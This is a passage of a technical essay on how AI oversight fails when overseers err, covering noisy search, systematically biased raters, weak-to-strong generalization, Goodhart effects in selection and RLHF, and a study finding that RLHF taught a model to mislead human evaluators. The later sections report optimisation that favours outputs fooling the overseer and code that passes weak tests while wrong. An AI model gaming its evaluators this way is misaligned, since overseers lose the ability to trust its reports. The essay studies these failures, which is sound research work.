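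The algorithm adds items in batches, each about as large as the list so far. It finds an approximate place for each new item with a noisy search, then re-sorts the list locally to fix the disorder the batch caused. This takes on the order of n log n steps, about as many as sorting with perfect comparisons. The guarantee covers error rates below 25% if every pair has the same rate, and below 1/11 (about 9%) if only an upper limit on the rates is known.

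A ranking can therefore still produce a good shortlist, because the best design will be near the top, within a distance that grows only logarithmically with the number of designs. The design in first place may not be the best one, and asking the overseer to compare the top two again will not settle whether it is.

### Mistakes that come in runs

Fatigue or haste can cause several wrong answers in a row. To allow for such runs, Xu limits the probability of whole sequences of errors instead of the probability of each error separately.

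Write down whether each answer so far was right or wrong, and call this record w. If errors were independent, w would have some probability P(w). Xu's condition is that, for every possible record of every length, its actual probability is at most

C × P(w)ˢ,

where C is at least one and s is above zero and at most one. With C = 1 and s = 1, the errors have to be independent. A smaller s leaves more room for dependence. For an overseer with Ana's error rate, ten mistakes at the start would have a probability of one in ten billion if errors were independent. With C = 1 and s = 0.9, the condition allows one in a billion.

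The condition limits the probability of the whole record, not of the next answer by itself, so a run of wrong answers can be certain given the past. While the answers are independent, the record's actual probability falls faster than the limit, and a gap opens between them. If the overseer then enters a run in which every answer is bound to be wrong, the actual probability stops falling while the limit continues to drop. The run can last until the two are equal. A long stretch of unpredictable answers therefore allows a short stretch of completely predictable mistakes, whose start can depend on everything that has happened before.

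Such runs can make one method worse than another even if the two perform equally well under independent errors. In one of Xu's examples, a machine has to finish 51 tasks, one after another, retrying each until the next random symbol is the one that task needs. Fifty tasks need a symbol that comes up 15 times in 16, and one needs the other symbol, which comes up once in 16. If the symbols are independent, the order of the tasks doesn't affect the total time. With C = 1 and s = 0.5, a machine that leaves the rare task until last can be certain to miss a deadline of 400 attempts, because the common symbol can keep coming up after the tasks that need it are finished. A machine that starts with the rare task misses the deadline less than 0.2% of the time, under any dependence between symbols that the limit allows.

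### A walk that may never end

The sharpest of these results concerns a problem without an overseer. In a satisfiability problem, a program must set true-or-false variables so that every clause on a list holds. Here each clause contains three statements, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and holds if at least one is correct. The result assumes that some unknown solution makes at least two of the three correct in every clause. The program picks any clause that fails and uses a random symbol to choose which of its three variables to flip.

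In a failing clause all three statements are wrong, so at least two of its three variables differ from the unknown solution. Flipping any one of those brings the program one step closer to the solution. With independent symbols, this is a walk towards a goal with an error rate of at most one third, and a program that starts h flips away needs at most 3h flips on average.

With dependent symbols, the outcome changes when s crosses a threshold of about 0.946. If s is above the threshold by a fixed margin, the average number of flips stays proportional to h, though the constant grows as the margin shrinks. At the threshold, the number of flips can grow with the cube of h. Below it, the program never finishes on some problems, no matter how it chooses among the failing clauses. Xu proves that the threshold is exact for this walk.

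The threshold leaves little room for predictable symbols. Suppose the source produces 90 independent symbols, repeats the last one five times, and then returns to independent symbols. The ratio of independent to repeated symbols is 18 to one, so s = 18/19, or about 0.947, and the walk is sure to finish. A ratio of 17 to one gives 0.944, which is too low for the guarantee, although the walk might still finish with that particular stream.

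Restarting mid-run changes the program's position but not the next symbol. It can still help if the program decides when to restart based on what has happened so far. Xu describes a three-state process in which any restart schedule fixed in advance can leave at least a 50% chance of never finishing. If the process instead restarts whenever it enters one particular state, it finishes with certainty, and long delays are exponentially rare.

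### Noisy search with correlated answers

In noisy search, the program must finish and return the right answer. Xu uses the backtracking walk for this, with extra confirmation steps for positions deeper in the tree. When s is above a threshold, the program again finishes, and its probability of returning a wrong answer is no more than a chosen limit. The program requires the overseer's error rate and the constant C in advance.

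For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is about 0.92. If C = 1 and the record is typical, with about one answer in ten wrong, the guarantee allows one mistake that is certain to happen for around every 86 ordinary answers. A run of five such mistakes requires about 430 ordinary answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover an overseer who has such runs more often than that.

A search that doesn't meet the threshold may still succeed, because Xu shows that the threshold is sufficient but does not show that it is necessary. The proof counts a step as harmful unless all three of the program's comparisons at a node are correct. In a wrong part of the tree, one correct comparison is often enough to send the program back, so the true threshold may be lower.

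## What can be learned from an overseer who is consistently wrong?

When an overseer misjudges similar questions in the same way, switching to a different question no longer helps. The search can then return the wrong result after the usual number of queries, with no sign of trouble.

### A confident search for the wrong setting

In the earlier example of a content filter with a million settings, suppose the first setting that is truly too lenient is number 500,000. A third overseer, Carla, is slightly too tolerant and judges as if it were number 520,000. Like Ana, she errs at random on 10% of queries and then says the opposite of what she normally would.

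Carla's error rate is 10% on most of the list. On settings 500,000 to 519,999, which make up 2% of the list, her standard is wrong, so she gives the right answer only when she slips, and her error rate is 90%. Her overall error rate is therefore 11.6%, hardly worse than Ana's 10%.

Gu and Xu's noisy binary search, set for a 10% error rate and a 1% risk of failure, needs roughly 43 answers from Carla, as many as it would need from Ana. It returns setting 520,000 with a probability of at least 99%. Carla's mistakes are independent slips relative to her own standard, so every condition of the proof holds, but the proof is about finding the point where her usual answer changes. The 1% is the risk of missing that point and doesn't include the distance from there to the true cut-off. Lowering the permitted risk to one in a million takes only about ten more questions, and the search still returns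 520,000.

Checks that use only Carla's answers don't reveal the problem either. Asking each question twice would expose Ben, but Carla repeats her answer in 82% of cases, the same as Ana. Angluin and Laird's method for estimating the error rate from the labels alone gives 10%, because the rule with the cut-off at 520,000 disagrees with Carla's answers only where she slips.

The band of wrong answers is small, but many of the search's questions fall in it. If Carla made no random errors, plain halving would take 20 questions, and eight of them would be in the band.

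### Two worlds with the same answers

No way of questioning Carla would reveal the true cut-off. Suppose it is 500,000 in world A, where she is too tolerant, and 520,000 in world B, where her standard is exactly right. Whatever setting the program asks about, she is as likely to call it too lenient in world A as in world B. In Irving's notation, the function H that describes the overseer is the same in both worlds, and only the correct answers c(x) differ.

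The program picks its first question before receiving any answers, so its choice cannot depend on which world it is in. Each reply is equally likely in both worlds, so each second question is too, and so on for any number of questions. The program therefore returns 500,000 with the same probability a in both worlds, and 520,000 with the same probability b. It fails with probability 1 − a in world A and 1 − b in world B. Since a + b cannot exceed one, the two failure probabilities add up to at least one, so the program fails at least half the time in at least one world.

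A compromise answer of 510,000 would be wrong by 10,000 settings in both worlds. No method can guarantee a smaller average distance from the truth in both.

In statistical terms, the true cut-off is not identifiable from Carla's answers, because they contain plenty of information about her own boundary but none about its distance from the true one. Random errors are a different problem, because enough answers can overcome them. An overseer who errs at random on 49% of queries supplies only about 0.0003 bits of information per answer, but by Gu and Xu's formula, about 80,000 answers would still be enough to find the right setting.

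Information from a source other than Carla can show the developers which world they are in. If they thought world B was nine times as likely as world A before the search, they should still think so after a million of Carla's answers. But if they learn from a reliable source that setting 510,000 is too lenient, they can rule out world B at once.

### A bound for biased feedback

Gaikwad (2025) applies a similar argument to RLHF in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*. A share α of requests is "hard", and feedback on those requests is biased. The two possible worlds differ only on the hard requests, where the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. A rater's label favours the truly better answer to a hard request with probability 1/2 + ε in the plus world and 1/2 − ε in the minus world. On all other requests, the labels are coin tosses.

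Write γ for the value lost by choosing answers that suit the wrong world. The paper's main theorem states that, after n queries, the expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ),

where κ is close to 8ε² when ε is small. The exponential makes this limit look severe, but it shrinks as n grows, which favours the learner. The formula requires only on the order of 1/(αε²) queries to make the loss small. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, it rules out reducing the loss to 1% of γ with fewer than about 790 queries. A developer could afford that many. The dependence on ε is also the same inverse square that appears for purely random errors at a rate of 1/2 − ε.

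Gaikwad then adds a flag that marks the hard requests. The program asks for one label on each flagged request only and goes with the majority. In the same example, it needs about 230 labels, and it takes about 4,600 requests to get that many hard ones.

The label model as written doesn't support this remedy. Suppose answer 1 to some hard request is better in the plus world and answer 2 is better in the minus world. With ε = 0.1, the label favours the better answer 60% of the time in the plus world but only 40% of the time in the minus world. It therefore favours answer 1 in 60% of cases in both worlds, so the learner sees the same distribution of labels in each.

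The proof seems to compare the wrong probabilities. It measures how easily data could distinguish a 60% chance from a 40% chance, but those are the chances that the label is correct, and the learner cannot observe whether a label is correct. The chance that the label favours answer 1 is 60% in both worlds, so the labels provide no evidence about which world is real. Replacing κ with zero in the formula gives a loss of γ/4 that no number of queries can reduce.

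The flag doesn't help either, because most labels on flagged requests favour answer 1 in both worlds. The program would also need information about whether the rater is usually right or usually wrong on those requests. If the labels favoured the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds, taking the majority would identify it, but the rater would then have only random errors. In the filter example, a warning that Carla's judgement is suspect between settings 500,000 and 520,000 would also leave both worlds possible.

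### Learning without assumptions about the errors

Agnostic learning avoids assumptions about where the errors fall by setting a different goal. It starts from a set of candidate rules, none of which has to fit the labels perfectly. If the best of these rules disagrees with the labels at rate ν, the learner must find a rule whose disagreement rate is at most ν + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance.

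In agnostic learning, success is measured against the overseer's labels, so a learner that questioned Carla would settle on a cut-off near 520,000 and meet its guarantee. The theory is still useful because it shows how much arbitrary errors hinder learning, even when the goal is only to match the overseer.

Letting a program choose its own questions, known as active learning, can greatly reduce the number of labels it needs. With perfect labels, finding a boundary on a line to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the cases arrive at random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if the program picks them, as in binary search. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed that this advantage can mostly disappear when no rule fits the labels perfectly. For any set of rules, there are situations in which every method of choosing questions needs at least on the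 order of ν²/ε² labels, where ν is the error rate of the best rule in the set.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened the bound to dν²/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Learning from randomly chosen cases takes on the order of dν/ε² labels in the same situations, so choosing which cases to ask about can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν.

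The table gives orders of magnitude for a single boundary, with constants left out and ν = 10% in the last two columns.

| Margin (ε) | Perfect labels, random cases | Perfect labels, chosen cases | 10% disagreement, random cases | 10% disagreement, chosen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 13 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

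With perfect labels the advantage of choosing keeps growing as the margin narrows. With 10% disagreement it stays at a factor of ten.

The proof uses one very common type of case with an obvious label and several rare types whose labels are close to coin tosses. For ν = 10% and ε = 1%, the rare types make up 24% of cases, and their more frequent label comes up only 58% of the time. The program saves queries by skipping the obvious type, but it must ask about each rare type many times to learn which label is more frequent.

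A program that needs only a rough answer can avoid most of these label requests. The bound is weak when ε is larger than ν. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) notes that A², the first general-purpose agnostic active learner, still needed exponentially fewer labels than passive learning at low accuracy in a few simple cases, including a boundary on a line.

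For about twenty years it was unclear whether choosing questions always helps an agnostic learner, because the general guarantees showed an improvement only for some sets of rules. Hanneke settled this in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* by proving that it helps for every set of rules. The main term in the number of queries is smaller than for random cases by a factor proportional to ν. Arbitrary errors can therefore remove most of the saving, but some always remains when ν is small.

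Beygelzimer and colleagues also gave a practical method, which keeps every rule that has done nearly as well as the best one so far. The probability that a new case is sent for labelling depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about it. The method then weights each label by the inverse of that probability, so a labelled case that had a 20% chance of being sent counts five times. In tests on five standard datasets, the method used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a program trained on all of them.

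The weights correct the bias that comes from asking about some kinds of case more often than others, but not bias in the answers. As Carla supplies more labels, the method moves closer to her cut-off.

### Do neural networks average errors out?

Reward models are neural networks, which can tolerate many bad labels. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues found that a network learning to recognise handwritten digits still performed well with 20 random labels for every correct one. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, an image with one correct label and 20 random ones has, on average, three labels for the right digit and two for each of the others. The right digit is still the most common label, even though six labels in seven are wrong.

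AI safety writers disagree about whether human raters are consistently wrong. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best way to predict their ratings is to learn the errors too. One participant gives the example of a theme park, where queues might fill 95% of the day but only about 30% of a visitor's memories. Ratings collected afterwards would make the day look better than it was, and collecting ratings from more visitors would not correct this.

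In a related online debate, one side saw the digit experiments as evidence against this worry. Rolnick and colleagues had also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits. Labelling many ones "seven" is a regular, easily described error, but the networks still mostly learned the right digit.

The other side replied that the correct label had always been at least as common as any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. If the wrong label had been more common than the correct one, a network that fitted the labels well would presumably have given the wrong digit. Accuracy did fall somewhat before the two labels were equally common, which wouldn't be expected if the networks simply learned the most common label, but they may just have had too little data.

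The reply seems right about what the digit experiments tested. They show that networks can tolerate a very high error rate as long as the right answer remains the most common one for each kind of question. In Carla's band, the right answer comes up only 10% of the time, and the experiments didn't include that situation.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments in which one model supervises another include consistent errors by the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which newer models have since overtaken.

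They measured success by how much of the gap between the small model and the large one the student recovers:

recovered gap = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. In one test with images, the teacher scored 56.6%, the student scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or about 42%.

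When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF.

The students did better than their teachers, but they also copied some of the teachers' mistakes. One critic estimated from the published charts that a typical student got about 34 of every 100 answers wrong on language tasks, and that it agreed with a mistaken teacher on 28 of those 34. Others objected that a student trained on correct labels would have made some of the same mistakes, and that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

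An appendix to the paper offers better evidence, because there Burns and colleagues changed the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. In one experiment on science questions, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features. The teacher could use only some of the student's features, so the student could in principle reproduce all the teacher's mistakes, and it did little better than the teacher. When the wrong labels were random flips instead, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it learned from.

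Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could imitate. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips were added, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Another experiment tested several rules for choosing which labels to make wrong, such as those on the longest questions or on the questions easiest for the strong model. Results varied widely even though the number of wrong labels was the same. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

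In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the teacher's verdict to every question. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions had raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but it achieved only 4.6% with the verdicts added.

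Whether human supervision resembles these extreme cases depends on how easily a model can predict a person's mistakes. The students in the main experiments were not very good at imitating their teachers, but Burns and colleagues warn that more capable models may be very good at imitating people.

A model trained on flawed labels can contain better information than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a model's internal features, and it reached 72% accuracy. When they first trained the model on the weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels therefore made the right answers easier to extract, but extracting them still required correct labels from another source.

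More recent theory explains how a student can overcome a teacher's systematic errors. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied simple linear classifiers. They excluded independent random label flips, which they considered too easy, and used a student that could copy its teacher exactly. The teacher's labels were barely better than guesses. With too few of these labels, the student did no better than guessing, but with enough, its error rate tended towards zero.

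This works because the feature that determines the true answer stands out more strongly in the student's data than in the teacher's. Small traces of the truth in the teacher's labels can therefore add up, while the teacher's errors are spread thinly over many other features and can cancel out. If an error lay along a single feature that also stood out in the student's data, there would be no reason to expect it to cancel.

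Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found three ways for a student to outperform its teacher in simple models. The student can smooth its predictions when the teacher has fitted its training data too closely. It can also favour a type of solution better suited to the task than the teacher's, or learn the easy features from the teacher and take the harder ones from its own earlier training.

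In all these cases the student has an advantage that doesn't come from the labels, so the results are consistent with the argument about two worlds. Earlier training might make world A look much more plausible than world B to a student that learns from Carla. If it doesn't, or if it favours the wrong world, her labels cannot correct the student.

### When systematic error is harmless or useful

A bias is easy to remove if its size is known. If Carla's cut-off is 520,000 settings and the developers know that this is 20,000 too high, they can subtract 20,000. If they know only that it is between 10,000 and 30,000 too high, the true cut-off lies between 490,000 and 510,000, and asking Carla more questions won't narrow that range.

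For yes-or-no questions, an overseer who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right, provided the program can distinguish the two. Reversing every answer turns a 90% error rate into 10%. An answer carries 0.53 bits of information at either error rate, and a full bit if the overseer is always wrong. Reversal is less useful with more than two options, because ruling out one answer leaves several others.

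Discovering a bias requires some access to the truth, though perhaps very little. One reliable test of setting 519,999, just below the one the search returned, would show that Carla had been too tolerant. If the settings were chosen at random, it would take 149 tests to have a 95% chance that at least one falls in her band.

Some biases make no difference because they never change a decision. Suppose another overseer is right everywhere except on settings 900,000 to 949,999, which she wrongly considers acceptable. Plain halving starts at setting 500,000, which she correctly judges too lenient, so the search never tests a higher setting. It still finds the right setting, even though she misjudges 5% of the list, more than twice the share Carla misjudges with her shifted standard. Similarly, a rater who scores every answer one point too high still ranks them correctly.

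One of the participants in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that a reward model can be slightly off as long as it is roughly right everywhere. Larger errors are dangerous when the model gives high scores to bad options, but they may do little harm where both the model and the true standard give very low scores, since a search for high scores will avoid those options anyway.

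Mistakes can even provide information that perfect answers would not. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in 2021 that a person's irrational choices can reveal more about what the person wants than rational choices would, but only to a learner with the right model of the irrationality. A simple case is an overseer who hesitates over difficult questions. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied searches in which the overseer declines to answer more often near the true boundary. Their program asks about three points in the remaining range, several times each. If the overseer declines significantly more often at the middle point than at one of the outer points, the program discards the end of the range beyond that outer point.

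Using the overseer's hesitation can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose that her chance of answering, and her advantage over a coin toss when she does answer, are both proportional to the distance from the boundary. Yan and colleagues' algorithm then needs on the order of 1/ε queries to locate the boundary to within ε, compared with 1/ε³ for an earlier method that couldn't use the pattern of hesitation. For ε = 1%, that is on the order of a hundred queries instead of a million. If she declines equally often throughout a stretch around the boundary, her hesitation doesn't help there, and the program has to rely on her answers.

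Carla probably finds settings near 520,000 the most difficult, because they look borderline to her, so her hesitation would point to the same wrong cut-off as her answers. If she instead hesitated most around 500,000, despite her shifted standard, the program could use that to find the true boundary. Even then, Yan and colleagues' guarantee wouldn't apply, because it requires her answers to be right at least half the time at every point.

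## Why does searching harder make a fixed error worse?

An overseer who wrongly approves a small, fixed set of candidates does little damage as long as the search rarely finds them. A search that tries more candidates finds more of the wrongly approved ones, and it may well return one because they pass the check.

### One good candidate in a thousand

Suppose one design in 1,000 is good, and the overseer accepts every good design and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, she accepts the good one and about 50 bad ones, so only about 2% of those she accepts are good.

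If her errors are random, the program can show her each design three times and keep only those she accepts every time. A bad design then gets through with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and about 89% of the accepted designs are good. If she wrongly accepts the same 50 bad designs each time, the extra checks remove none of them, and still only 2% of the accepted designs are good.

Repeating the check helps much less if even a small share of her errors are persistent. If nine tenths of her wrong acceptances are random slips and one tenth are persistent, five bad designs in every 1,000 pass every check. Three checks then raise the share of good designs among those she accepts to 16%, and more checks cannot raise it above 17%.

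Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of searching longer. The program examines N candidates and submits one at random from those the overseer accepts. Write p for the share of candidates that are good, τ for the chance that the overseer accepts a good one, and f for the chance that she accepts a bad one. She accepts any given candidate with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the program submits a good one with probability

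(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second bracketed term is the chance that she accepts a candidate, which approaches one as N grows. The fraction τp/s is the share of accepted candidates that are good. It doesn't depend on N, so it limits what a longer search can achieve.

| Designs examined | Chance that at least one is good | Chance of submitting a good one, same designs fool her each time | Chance of submitting a good one, three independent checks |
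|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% | 60% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.0% | 89% |

With ten designs, the flawed overseer is nearly as useful as a perfect one, because she probably won't see a bad design that fools her. Her errors begin to dominate once N is around 1/f, which is 20 here. A small trial of the search could therefore look reassuring but provide little evidence about a large one.

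Asking again can even lower the share of accepted designs that are good. Suppose the overseer accepts a good design 90% of the time, and 5% of the bad designs are misleading enough that she accepts each one 70% of the time. After one check, 2.5% of the accepted designs are good. If she judges each design many times and the program follows the majority, every misleading design gets through and the share drops to 2.0%. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. AI judges met this condition on MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

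In the cases so far, more searching has only stopped helping, but it starts to do harm when tasks differ in difficulty and a wrong result is worse than none. Suppose half of a program's problems are easy and it solves them on 50% of attempts, while the other half are hard and it solves them on 0.1%. A checker passes every right solution and 5% of wrong ones, and the program tries each problem until a solution passes. Solutions that pass on the first attempt are right 87% of the time, but those that pass on the tenth are right only 4% of the time, because almost all the problems left by then are hard.

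Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They checked solutions with each problem's original automatic tests, and used a much larger set of tests to establish which solutions were correct. When accepting a wrong solution carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried none. For weak models and large penalties, it could be zero. Weaker models also got wrong solutions past the original tests more often, so some could not match one attempt by a strong model however long they searched. Although the checkers were tests and not people, the study does measure persistent errors, because a test always gives the same verdict on the same solution.

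### Natural and induced distributions

The overseer in the design example is right about 95% of randomly chosen designs, but she is wrong about 50 of the 51 she accepts. If the program shows her those 51 again, her error rate is 98%, although her judgement hasn't changed.

The overseer is 95% accurate on the natural distribution, the mix of questions people ordinarily use to measure accuracy. But she is wrong 98% of the time on the induced distribution, the mix the search presents to her, because the search has selected for questions she gets wrong.

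The size of the search limits how far this can go. Suppose an overseer errs on a share ε of the natural distribution, always on the same candidates, and the program draws N candidates from that distribution and returns the one she rates highest. The returned candidate is one she misjudges with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

because at least one of the N has to be of that kind. For an overseer who is right 99.9% of the time, this is 1% when N is 10 and 63% when N is 1,000. The search reaches the limit if her mistakes consist of giving top ratings to bad candidates.

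The limit assumes that candidates come from the natural distribution. A program that constructs its own questions can concentrate on errors much faster, as the halving search did with Carla's band of wrong answers.

Such a shift can eliminate the benefit of oversight. In the earlier example with Ben, if the program's own accuracy stays at 80% on the new mix, his oversight does net harm once more than a fifth of the questions come from the tenth he always gets wrong. Developers can record which questions come up in a search, but measuring how often the overseer answers them correctly is harder because it requires knowing the correct answers.

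### Selecting candidates and training on approval

Training changes what a program produces, whereas selection only chooses among outputs the program would have produced anyway. Picking the best of N outputs makes any particular output at most N times as likely.

Suppose developers train the design program to imitate the designs the overseer accepted. For every good design, the training data contain about 50 bad ones that fooled her. If the program learns to reproduce this mix, her approval rate rises from 5% to 100%, but only 2% of the designs are good, up from 0.1%. The program has mostly learned to make bad designs that she accepts. It may also generalise and produce misleading designs of kinds the original program would never have made.

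RLHF uses scores instead of plain acceptance, so small differences between approved designs matter too. It usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse an idealised version in which training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty. The trained model then produces each output with a probability proportional to

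(original probability) × e^(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

In the design example, suppose the overseer scores each good design 1, each obviously bad design 0, and each misleading design 1.1, because the overseer slightly prefers misleading designs to good ones. As the penalty weakens, training first removes the obviously bad designs, then gradually replaces the good designs with misleading ones.

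| Penalty strength (β) | Share of good designs | Share of misleading designs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.01% | almost 100% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so someone who watched only the scores would have no reason to stop. True quality peaks at about 1.1% and then falls below its starting point, even though the overseer's error is the same in every row.

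### When a higher score still means higher quality

A score can contain errors and still be a good guide. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. They ask how the average V among candidates scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises and the search becomes more selective.

If quality V and error X are independent and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a high score is on average half quality and half error. A candidate with a score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 8 has an expected quality of 4. The score overstates quality, but selecting harder still raises expected quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that this rise has no limit if quality has no upper bound and the error is independent with sufficiently light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare.

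The probability of a heavy-tailed error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, so extreme values are uncommon but not negligible. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve and the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. The chance that quality exceeds 6 is about one in a billion, while the chance that the error does is about one in 200. A candidate that scores far above 6 almost certainly does so because of a large error, and its quality is likely to be ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to that of a random candidate as the selection threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

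When the error is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty doesn't reliably help. Suppose the original model produces an output that scores 10,000 once in a billion attempts. Raising this to once in 1,000 adds 10 to the average score but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. By comparison, always picking the better of two answers adds about 0.19 to the divergence. A model can therefore get a very high average score with almost no penalty while behaving as before in 99.9% of cases. The proof shows that such models exist, not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under the standard penalty.

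Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments measured the scores and not the errors in them.

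An overseer's systematic errors probably depend on quality, and this dependence can stop the gains from searching harder even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve. The score is exactly right for candidates whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but for the ordinary candidates in between it includes a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so a test for bias would not detect it. Yet among candidates that score above 5, the ordinary ones outnumber the excellent ones by about 19,000 to one, and the average quality is only 0.36.

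The average quality in this example tends to one as the threshold rises, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because better ordinary candidates need a smaller favourable error to pass. Their main point still holds. If an error with the same standard deviation affected all candidates equally, the average quality above a threshold of 20 would be about 4 and would keep growing. With the dependent error, it can never exceed one by any useful amount, however selective the search.

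Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, quality and error follow a joint bell curve. With a for the variance of quality, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, the average quality above a high threshold m is close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If quality varies more than the error does, harder selection always raises quality. This outcome is called benign because quality rises even though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the candidates that pass.

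The formula turns negative when a + c is below zero, which requires large errors that strongly favour poor candidates. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. Higher scores would then go with lower quality among ordinary candidates too, so an ordinary accuracy test would expose the problem. A joint bell curve makes the relation between score and quality a straight line, so the natural distribution is a fair guide to the induced one. Kwa's example, where the light-tailed error depends on quality in a less regular way, shows that this isn't true of light tails in general.

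In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. With one choice of parameters, one candidate in 10,000 scores above 100, and the average quality of those candidates is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a candidate picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, where selection does harm, and distinguishes it from the weak form, where selection is merely useless.

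Majka and El-Mhamdi report that, in their example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. That is true at a fixed threshold, but fewer candidates pass the threshold when the tail is lighter. For a fixed share of passing candidates, the shape of the tail makes no difference, because the average quality of the selected candidates roughly equals that share. Quality falls because large errors are linked to low quality.

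In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that optimizing too hard against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. The most likely explanation is dependence between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad, because the reward models they examined seemed light-tailed.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem.

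The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through a freelance website and ten students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, for which they could write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

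The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the passages, these were reward models trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
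|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators also tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

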